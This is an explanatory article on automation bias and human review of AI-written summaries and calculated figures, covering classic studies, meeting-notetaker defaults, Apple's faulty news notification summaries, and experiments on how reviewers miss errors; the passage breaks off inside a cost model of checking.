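# Automation bias and human review of AI outputs before they are sent or filed

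## What is automation bias, and how does machine-written text reach people unreviewed?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s while studying how pilots used cockpit computers. It is now a practical concern in offices, hospitals and police forces, where software writes summaries, replies and records, or calculates scores, and can deliver them before anyone has read them.

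Meeting summaries are an ordinary example. Google Meet, a video-meeting service, has a feature called "Take notes for me" that uses an AI model to turn the conversation into a written document. According to Google's help page, the software files the document with the meeting organiser shortly after the call ends and e-mails a link to a list of recipients. In July 2025, Google added the summary itself and a list of "suggested next steps" to that e-mail (Google, 2025). By default, the e-mail goes to everyone in the organisation who was on the calendar entry, whether or not they attended. Google warns that the summary can be incomplete or inaccurate, but the steps it describes do not require the organiser to read the notes before colleagues do.

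If e-mailed meeting notes record a postponed decision as final, someone who attended may spot the mistake, but an invitee who skipped the call has only the e-mail to rely on.

### Bias, complacency and reliance

Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, did much of the work that established the term. They and their colleagues described automation bias as using a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a machine output that is wrong. For example, a colleague starts a task that machine-written meeting notes assigned to her by mistake. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the machine did not mention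 it. For example, the notes leave out a deadline and the team misses it.

Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means watching a machine too little because one assumes it is working. Researchers long treated the two as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain them. It found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In office work, complacency and bias are hard to tell apart. For example, a clerk who approves forty machine-drafted letters between phone calls is both watching too little and accepting what the machine wrote.

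People can also trust a machine too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or over-reliance, from disuse, or under-reliance, in which people switch off or ignore a useful aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit software for security flaws, notes in its review of this research that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. The goal is trust that matches how reliable the machine is. This makes any safeguard harder to assess, because a reviewer who rejects more drafts will catch more faulty ones but may also throw out more good ones.

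### The early research

Concern about automation bias predates the term. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants with some examples from flight decks, argued that automating a job can expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

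Bainbridge also wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and that operators will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same problem affects any procedure that ends in a signature or a click on "approve", which is only weak evidence that the person read the text. Bainbridge based these arguments on other people's studies and on knowledge of plants, however, and did not report an experiment.

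*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA after four years of work with Mosier, includes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when any of several gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended an action. The experimenters warned those students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

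Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without a prompt, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, about two in three, although correct gauges were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They followed it anyway, which is evidence against the idea that automation bias is simply too much trust in machines, so lowering people's opinion of a tool may not make them check it.

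Yet the aid helped overall. Its users got 88.67 of the 100 events right, against 83.68 for the others. They gained about 11 events on the 88 that the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. If their habits had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it got roughly one event in five wrong. The exact rates do not carry over from undergraduates with ten seconds to respond to a gauge to officials reading draft letters, but the pattern does seem to. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through flight scenarios that contained automation failures. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions, found both omission and commission errors, along with a dramatic fall in prescribing errors when the warnings were correct.

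### Five steps from generation to use

A machine-made output can pass through five steps on its way to the person who relies on it.

1. Generation: a model writes the text or calculates the figure.
2. Machine check: other software tests the result, for instance by comparing a total with the entries behind it.
3. Human review: a person reads the output and approves, edits or rejects it.
4. Routing: software delivers the output to a message thread, a record or an inbox.
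5. Use: someone reads it and acts.

Many products send out the text they generate quickly and without human review. The Associated Press' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reported that an AI notetaker can send a recap and a to-do list to all participants seconds after an hour-long video conference. A single setting can determine whether a person has the chance to review the text first. Stony Brook University's *Sharing Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summaries*, a guide for staff, describes a default in which only the host receives the first e-mail and can edit, share or delete the summary. A host who turns on automatic sharing removes this opportunity for review. Google lets an organisation's administrator set the default recipients and prevent hosts from changing them, so hosts may not have a choice.

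Accurate machine-written text can still go to the wrong person. Legal 500's *Before You Hit “Record”* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit by a woman whose managers dismissed her in a video meeting. She alleges that they kept talking after she left, unaware that the AI notetaker was still recording, and that one said he hoped to hire "a relatively strapping young man". The notetaker then e-mailed her a link to the whole transcript. The allegations remain unproven, but preventing what she describes would have required someone to check who was about to receive the transcript, not just whether it was accurate.

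The recipient usually cannot see which of the earlier steps took place, sometimes by design. Nylas, which sells e-mail and calendar tools to software developers, advises them to send AI meeting recaps from the host's own address, because the recap then "looks like a normal message from a colleague" and people open it. It also suggests keeping the recap short enough to read in the ten seconds that most people give it. A reader will reasonably assume that the host wrote the recap, or at least read it. One reader accepting a wrong statement can be enough to spread it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that once AI agents work inside a business process, a wrong judgement can become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning.

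Designers have six main controls to place along this path.

| Control | Where it sits | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every item | Human review, before routing | A person approves each output, and the software holds it until then |
| Selective review | Machine check, which feeds human review | Software sends some outputs to a person, chosen by risk or by a failed check, and releases the rest |
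| Approval prompt | Immediately before an AI agent acts | The agent asks its user to allow or refuse one action, such as sending an e-mail |
| Label | Attached at routing, read at use | A notice informs the recipient that a machine produced the item, or that nobody has checked it |
| Audit after delivery | After routing | A person examines a sample of delivered items to find faults and estimate how common they are |
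| Recall or undo | After routing, ideally before use | The sender withdraws the item or reverses the action |

Aviation researchers have drawn similar distinctions. A MITRE paper on cockpit automation describes a 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris. At one level, the system acts once the human agrees, as with sign-off and approval prompts. At the next, the system acts and the human can only veto, which is roughly like having an undo button. At the top level, the system decides and acts while the human does nothing, as with a summary that is sent automatically.

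Controls before routing delay every item, including the good ones. Controls after routing take less time, but they work only if someone notices the fault and the action can be reversed. An office can delete a calendar entry but cannot take back a letter that a customer has read. Labels shift the work of checking to the recipient, who is often the least equipped to do it.

### Why summaries and calculated figures are harder to check

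In most of the classic experiments, a machine recommended an action and people could see the evidence for or against it. Students in Skitka's simulator could check the aid's instruction against the gauge that contradicted it. Similarly, a doctor who sees a warning about two drugs can look at the patient's medication list.

The MITRE paper cites a 2000 scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that distinguishes between automating the gathering of information, its analysis, and the choice of what to do. A recommendation automates the choice but can leave the information in front of the person. A summary automates the gathering and analysis, so the person reading it sees only the machine's version of events. If meeting notes leave out an objection that someone raised, nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

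In a meeting summary, omission errors take much more work to catch than commission errors. A reviewer can check a claim in the summary by searching the transcript for one passage, but checking whether the summary left out something important requires going through the whole meeting, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. *Trusting the Tool* reports a related result from research on AI-assisted decisions, where explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. Linking each sentence of a summary to its source would help reviewers catch wrong claims but would do little to reveal missing ones.

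Derived metrics, meaning figures, scores or ratings that a machine calculates from source data, have the same problem. An expenses total looks equally plausible whether or not the software skipped a row, and a reader cannot tell from a risk score of 7 that the program read a weight in pounds as kilograms. Google's notes can include a section that marks each decision in a meeting as "Aligned", "Disagreed" or "Shelved", and a reader cannot reconstruct the discussion from that one word. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a fluent paragraph or a tidy number looks much the same when it is wrong.

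### How many wrong items get through

The effect of review on the number of mistakes that reach people comes down to a simple product:

wrong items delivered = number of items × error rate × miss rate

The error rate is the share of outputs that are faulty, and the miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer lets through. If 5% of 1,000 drafts are faulty and a reviewer misses 40% of those, then 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 20 faulty drafts go out. With no review, the miss rate is 100% and all 50 faulty drafts go out. These figures are illustrative.

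Selective review adds a second way to miss a fault, because the machine check may never send the faulty draft to a person. If the check sends the reviewer 80% of the 50 faulty drafts and the reviewer again misses 40% of those, the reviewer stops 24 and 26 go out. Reading everything would stop 30, assuming the reviewer is equally careful in both cases. But a reviewer with far fewer drafts to read might be more careful. At a miss rate of 25%, selective review would also stop 30, with much less reading.

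The miss rate may also rise as the error rate falls. Bainbridge's operators stopped watching systems that worked well, and reviewers may do the same. Halving the error rate to 2.5% halves the number of wrong items sent only if the miss rate stays the same. If the miss rate rose from 40% to 80%, 20 wrong items would still go out. Reviewers also miss faults for other reasons, such as workload.

The formula leaves out correct drafts that a reviewer spoils or rejects, and it gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong dose. It also counts items, not readers, so a faulty summary sent to fifteen invitees counts as one wrong item even though fifteen people might act on it.

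## Do people treat unreviewed summaries and machine-made figures as fact?

A wrong summary or figure does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. In experiments people usually do, even when they watched the event themselves or have the evidence on the same screen. Some of the best-known tests gave readers only faulty summaries, so they measure the effect of an error but not how often errors occur. Estimating how often people are misled in ordinary use also requires a separate count of errors.

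### Buying on the strength of a summary

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at UC San Diego measured how AI summaries affect shoppers in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They had six language models summarise product reviews and broadcast interviews. Another model labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

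The team then recruited 70 people for a buying test using neutral or negative reviews that a model had summarised as positive. Participants chose between two makers of a household product, such as an electric kettle or a video doorbell, without knowing which review a model had reworked, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*. They chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading the positive summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original review, Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported. They would also pay 4.5% more for it.

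The gap is 31 percentage points, meaning people chose the product 60% more often, although the paper's abstract describes them as 32% more likely to buy. Since 52.3% is close to an even split between the two products, the original reviews probably gave people little reason to prefer either one.

The mistake tested in the experiment is much rarer than the 26% figure suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, about 4% of each model's review summaries turned neutral or negative text positive. Models more often turned positive reviews neutral, in 6% to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. If 4% of summaries make a product sound better than the review did, and each raises the share of buyers by 31 percentage points, the mistake adds a little over one purchase per 100 readers. Summaries that turn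 positive reviews neutral presumably reduce sales, but the experiment did not include them.

Some of the recorded changes in tone may also be labelling errors. The labelling model matched customers' own star ratings 92% of the time, and it had to label both the review and the summary in each pair. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the study had no comparison with human summarisers, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that the study cannot show whether people would do better. Most of the models tested were also old or small. The team added two newer ones, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the tone of reviews more often than three of the four original models did.

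### Opinions formed from a search page

Even an accurate summary can influence people. In a 2025 Morning Consult survey, cited by Quan and Shen (2026) in *Soft Deception by Design*, 58% of American adults said they refer to AI summaries when they search online. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

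People's attitudes shifted in the direction of the summary they saw, by about a quarter of a standard deviation whether it was favourable or stressed harms. The average reader of a favourable summary had a more favourable view than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. Summaries that stressed harms also lowered people's stated intention to do the thing in question and their support for policies that favour it, though by slightly less than they shifted attitudes. Favourable summaries had no clear effect on either, but the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes a little more than those in the middle, but position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

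People who knew little about the topic were more easily swayed by favourable summaries, and people who trusted AI in general were more easily swayed by most summaries. However, the comparison group saw no summary, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of an AI summary from that of any short, one-sided paragraph.

### Remembering something the reader saw

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether first-hand experience helps people catch mistakes, as attending a meeting might help someone catch an error in the notes. The study used two 25-second animated clips of a road accident. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. One clip has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign.

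The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a factual, neutral summary of each clip, five times per model. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reported that each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and that 60% added details that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians.

According to *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, a Czech news report on the study published by Centrum.cz, 30% of ChatGPT's summaries contained a serious inaccuracy, compared with all of Gemini's. Both models left out about half of the central details, and omissions are harder for reviewers to see than misstatements. The study covered only twenty summaries of two nearly identical clips, so it cannot establish an error rate for video summaries in general.

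For the memory test, the researchers analysed answers from 328 people who watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. Some read a summary that matched the video, and others read one in which the researchers had swapped the road sign. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video itself. On the question about the sign, 83.6% of people who read the matching summary were right, compared with 44.8% of those who read the altered one. People had not simply forgotten the clip, because 96.6% correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or by night.

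The 39-point gap probably combines two effects, since the accurate summary may have reminded some people of the right sign while the false one misled others. The 44.8% is also hard to interpret, because people who remember nothing will be right about half the time when they choose between two options. The false text may have replaced people's memories, or they may have been unsure and gone with what they had read most recently. Psychologists have argued over these explanations since the 1980s. Under either one, a person who approves meeting notes from memory lets the mistake through.

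Sim and colleagues modelled their test on a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, who swapped the same two signs. Loftus and her colleagues found that misleading information reduced people's accuracy more when they received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the event. If this holds for office work, an attendee who checks the notes the same afternoon should catch more errors than one who checks them a week later.

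The researchers also varied what readers believed about the author. Among people who read the swapped sign, 46.3% of those who thought an AI had written the summary answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*. A difference that small could easily be chance. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reported that neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it protected readers.

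The experiment tested a false detail that the researchers had added to the text. It did not test what happens when a summary leaves something out, which was the models' most common failure. Another experiment supports the basic result. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, gave them an AI-generated police report on it. Errors in such a report distorted people's memory of the incident. In a conference abstract, Spearing and colleagues report that actively reviewing the report gave partial protection, so checking a text seems safer than just reading it.

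All these participants had something to compare the text with, but an official who decides an asylum claim from a summary of an interview that someone else conducted has no memory of the interview.

### Ratings and calculated figures

Radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from harmless to almost certainly cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 X-rays with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten X-rays came with correct ratings, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 came with wrong ratings.

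| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the machine's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the X-rays that the AI had rated wrongly. They could see the X-rays and were trained to interpret them. A manager who receives a risk score without the data behind it has neither the evidence nor the training to check it, and seems unlikely to do better.

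The drop somewhat overstates the harm. Dratsch and colleagues compared X-rays that had a correct rating with X-rays that had an incorrect one. The correct ratings presumably helped some radiologists, so their unaided score might have been lower than 80%. A system that is wrong on 12 of 40 X-rays would also be unlikely to last in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limits, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

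The same review describes trials in which machine assistance clearly helped. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that marks possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. One plausible reason for the different results is how long it takes to check the machine's output. A doctor can judge a marked spot in seconds, but checking a rating for a whole X-ray means reading the X-ray again.

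A score can also be poor in a way that no single case reveals. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a deployed model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means that if one picks a patient with sepsis and a patient without it at random, the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A doctor might notice that a score does not fit a particular patient, but someone has to compare hundreds of scores with what happened later to discover that they barely separate patients with sepsis from those without it.

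A machine check is more useful for an expenses total than for a risk score, because a total has one right answer that a second program can recompute from the same entries. The check won't catch errors in the entries, such as a misread receipt, because both programs will then produce the same wrong total. The X-ray results don't transfer directly to totals. Readers may be even less inclined to question a sum, because few people expect a computer to add incorrectly, whereas radiologists expect to disagree with each other about an image.

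### Apple's news notifications

In late 2024 Apple released a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. One of them condensed several notifications from the same app into a line or two and displayed the result under that app's icon. In December 2024 the BBC complained that iPhones had shown, under its name, a false headline that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the American health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this.

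Other publishers had the same problem. One summary of New York Times alerts reported that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In January 2025, a summary of BBC alerts declared Luke Littler the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final.

BBC editors had written and checked the original headlines, but nobody checked the summaries before phones displayed them. A person glancing at a locked phone saw the BBC's icon and had good reason to think the BBC had published the claim. Opening the notifications would have shown the original text, but the summaries were meant to save people from doing that.

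Apple first promised to mark summaries more clearly. In mid-January 2025 it switched them off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and in the public version later that month. Summaries of other apps' notifications continued, in italics. News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's software, as an option users can turn on. Apple added a warning that summarising may change the meaning of the original headlines.

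These measures were a recall, a label and a choice for the user, and none of them required a person to check the summaries before users saw them. Such review was never practical for text that a phone writes from one user's own notifications. A reader who takes the warning seriously has to open the article, which makes the summary pointless. Publishers' complaints establish that the errors reached the public under a trusted name, but not how many people believed the false headlines. Apple withdrew the feature for news about a month after the BBC's complaint.

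The Netanyahu error arose from a lost qualification, and longer summaries lose qualifications too. *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (Inside Higher Ed, 2025) reported that Dutch and British researchers analysed almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers. GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to state a conclusion too generally. Two models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were nine and 39 times as likely. One summary turned the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" into a claim that it was an effective and safe treatment. The models were about twice as likely to overstate findings when told to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. These models are now two or more years old, and the researchers found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most faithful, so the rates should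 not be assumed to hold for current models. The type of error still matters, because a sentence without its qualification looks complete to a reader who has not seen the original.

### When summaries help, and when readers distrust them

In two experiments on historical topics, people who read AI summaries scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. This was true whether or not they knew that an AI had written the text, and even when the summary had a political slant. The slant is a concern because readers of a clear text can absorb it along with the facts.

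Simplicity may explain part of the gain. David Markowitz, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, compared lay summaries of scientific articles with the scientists' own abstracts. He concluded that AI can simplify scientific information and improve how people understand research, according to PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists*.

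In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had people learn about topics such as gardening and health, either from a chatbot or by searching the web. The chatbot users learned faster but gained shallower knowledge and offered fewer concrete facts afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*. Other people also rated the advice the chatbot users then wrote as less informative and less trustworthy.

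These findings are compatible because the experiments compared AI summaries with different things. A well-written summary can be better than another finished text on the same topic, but it does not replace the work of reading and combining several sources. Someone who only needs the gist of a meeting may be better served by the machine's notes than by a colleague's rambling e-mail, but someone who has to approve those notes needs the kind of knowledge that comes from the sources.

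The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a test in which 3,793 British and American adults faced four scenarios that usually lead people into biased decisions, such as continuing to spend on a failing project because they have already spent so much. Some participants saw AI advice by default, some had to click for it, some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect, and some saw none. The advice could reduce people's biases, but the effect depended on how the advice was designed and on the bias in question.

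Many people are suspicious of text they know is machine-written. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. This does little for accuracy, because readers who discount true and false headlines equally are no better at telling them apart.

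Shoppers may react in the same way. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi and colleagues, describes a nine-month field experiment on a car-selling website in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some customers saw review summaries labelled as the work of a human editor, others saw summaries labelled as AI-generated, and others saw unlabelled summaries. The title indicates that disclosing AI use backfired, but Holtz, who commented on the work at a conference, thought its statistical inference and framing were the main things to improve.

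However, distrust does not necessarily protect people from errors. Sim and colleagues' participants were misled about as often whether or not they believed that an AI had written the summary. A low opinion of the automated aid did not protect Skitka's students either. If readers can doubt a text and still absorb its mistakes, labeling summaries as unreviewed may make the accurate ones somewhat less credible without preventing the faulty ones from misleading people.

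## Why do reviewers miss errors, and does training help?

Unlike the shoppers and eyewitnesses in the experiments above, reviewers have been told to look for mistakes, but they still miss many. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

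The prescribing software gave correct warnings for three patients and no warnings for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the same screen.

| Warnings | Students missed the unsafe medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
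|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed 49% of the unsafe medicines when the software gave no warnings, so much of the failure came from limited knowledge or care. Automation bias accounts for the rise to 78%. Some students presumably took the lack of a warning to mean the medicine was safe. Others may have dealt with the false warning and assumed they had found the problem. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the missing warning and the false one always occurred together.

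### Workload and interruptions

Parasuraman and Manzey's review traced complacency to attention, because people with several things to do look less at the part a machine handles. Lyell and colleagues tested this by interrupting students on some cases with a dose calculation that required them to remember three facts, and by making other cases more complex, with eight medicines instead of three and 17 facts to consider instead of six. Neither change made students miss more unsafe medicines. When the warnings were faulty, students missed the unsafe medicine 79% of the time on simple cases, 79% when interrupted and 75% on complex cases.

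This was a fairly weak test of workload. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so students could easily resume after an interruption. Without warnings, students did about as badly on simple cases as on complex ones, so the extra facts may not have made the task much harder.

Reviewers in a busy office face pressure that the experiment's participants did not. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each extra minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so the best amount of checking falls as the queue becomes more congested. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, and one admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. A heavy workload probably makes reviewers miss more errors. But Lyell's students made these mistakes on short, uninterrupted cases too, so lighter caseloads alone are unlikely to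 prevent them.

### Errors that are rare

Someone who reviews the output of an accurate system is looking for rare errors, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one image in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Miss rates fell as cancerous images became more common.

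The researchers told the students the proportion before each batch, which may be part of the explanation. If only one cell in ten is cancerous, an ambiguous cell is probably healthy, so calling it healthy leads to the fewest mistakes overall. Students also raised fewer false alarms when cancer was rare. This strategy is poor when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. When one image in ten was cancerous, the majority vote of seven people missed more cancerous cells than the average individual did, because a majority vote amplifies any mistake that most people make. An office could instead hold an item if any one reviewer objects, which would catch more faults but also delay more good items.

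Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images was cancerous. The researchers mixed in other images with known answers and told people immediately whether they had got those right. When one in five of these feedback images was also cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When the researchers raised the share to half, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The participants judged images and not a machine's output, but the result suggests that reviewers adjust to how often they see faults, even when an organisation has planted some of them.

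In an experiment closer to reviewing AI output, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote a program that visibly failed the available checks, and sometimes one that passed them but had a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then a task the agent did correctly. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that the effect can fade after a single success.

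### The first answer on the page

Anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first suggestion one sees, cannot fully explain why reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who starts from a machine's draft may adjust it only slightly when the right answer is quite different. But Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment in which family doctors chose a drug for each case before seeing computer advice. When the advice was wrong, some switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Forming a view before seeing the machine's therefore does not always prevent these errors.

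People might also form a first impression of the machine and then stop checking. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. The first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

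This made no meaningful difference to people's judgments of the other seven figures. Either they assessed each figure afresh, or they already had opinions about AI that three examples could not change. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, so first impressions may matter in some tasks. In office work, a few obvious mistakes in a tool's first week may not keep reviewers alert in its second month.

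### Looking without taking it in

Some reviewers read the relevant line in the right document and still approve the mistake. Lyell and colleagues cite two experiments in which some participants looked at all the information they needed to see that an automated aid was wrong, but followed it anyway. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". It is like reading past a typo because you already know what the sentence is supposed to say.

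Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where programmers looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt. The programmers were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

Time spent reading is a poor guide to understanding. Beck's participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged correctly and 55 seconds on those they got wrong. Slower participants were somewhat more accurate in a statistical model that also accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes. But an organisation that logs how long each reviewer keeps a document open learns little about any single approval.

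Reviewers also miss some errors because they don't understand the rule that makes a figure wrong, and this can happen even when they read carefully. Beck's participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for a valid emissions figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

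### The reviewer's attitude to AI

Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants about AI and automation a week before the task, and attitude was the strongest predictor of performance. People who viewed AI favourably accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, cites a 2024 study that similarly found people were more likely to agree with an AI system's inaccurate information if they saw the system as more beneficial.

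Beck's team measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptical people may simply be more careful. The experiments by Skitka and by Sim and colleagues make that plausible, since doubts about the machine gave people little protection in either experiment. An employer might benefit from choosing sceptical reviewers, but it is less clear that making existing reviewers more sceptical would have the same effect.

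Feeling more responsible may not make reviewers check more. Macnamara cites research in which people relied on an algorithm's decisions more when they felt more responsible for the outcome. This may be because following the official tool seems easier to defend than overruling it.

### Checking as a cost

All these explanations treat a missed error as a failure of attention or judgement. Economists start from a different question: is the check worth the reviewer's time? A reviewer gains from checking an item only if

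p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the item contains an error, d is the chance that checking finds it, L is the loss that the reviewer bears if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a clerk in a housing office approves letters drafted by an AI model. Checking a letter against the file takes two minutes and finds 60% of errors. If a faulty letter goes out, the clerk spends an hour on complaints and corrections. When one letter in ten is faulty, a check saves the clerk 0.10 × 0.6 × 60 = 3.6 minutes on average, which is more than the two minutes it takes. The office then buys a better model, which gets one letter in twenty wrong. A check now saves only 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on average, so the clerk saves time by approving letters unread.

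Out of 1,000 letters, 40 faulty ones (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40) would go out with the old model and a clerk who checks, compared with 50 with the better model and a clerk who does not.

The tenant who receives a faulty letter may lose much more than an hour, for example by missing a deadline for an appeal. If the tenant loses ten hours, the combined loss is 660 minutes, and a check saves the two of them an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 660 = 19.8 minutes, about ten times as long as it takes. On these figures, the clerk stops checking once fewer than about 5.6% of letters are faulty, but checking would remain worthwhile overall until the rate fell to about 0.5%.

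In reality a reviewer can also choose how carefully to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice using the mathematics of search. If an item contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. A sensible reviewer keeps looking until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save, which happens when

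p × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (L − R)

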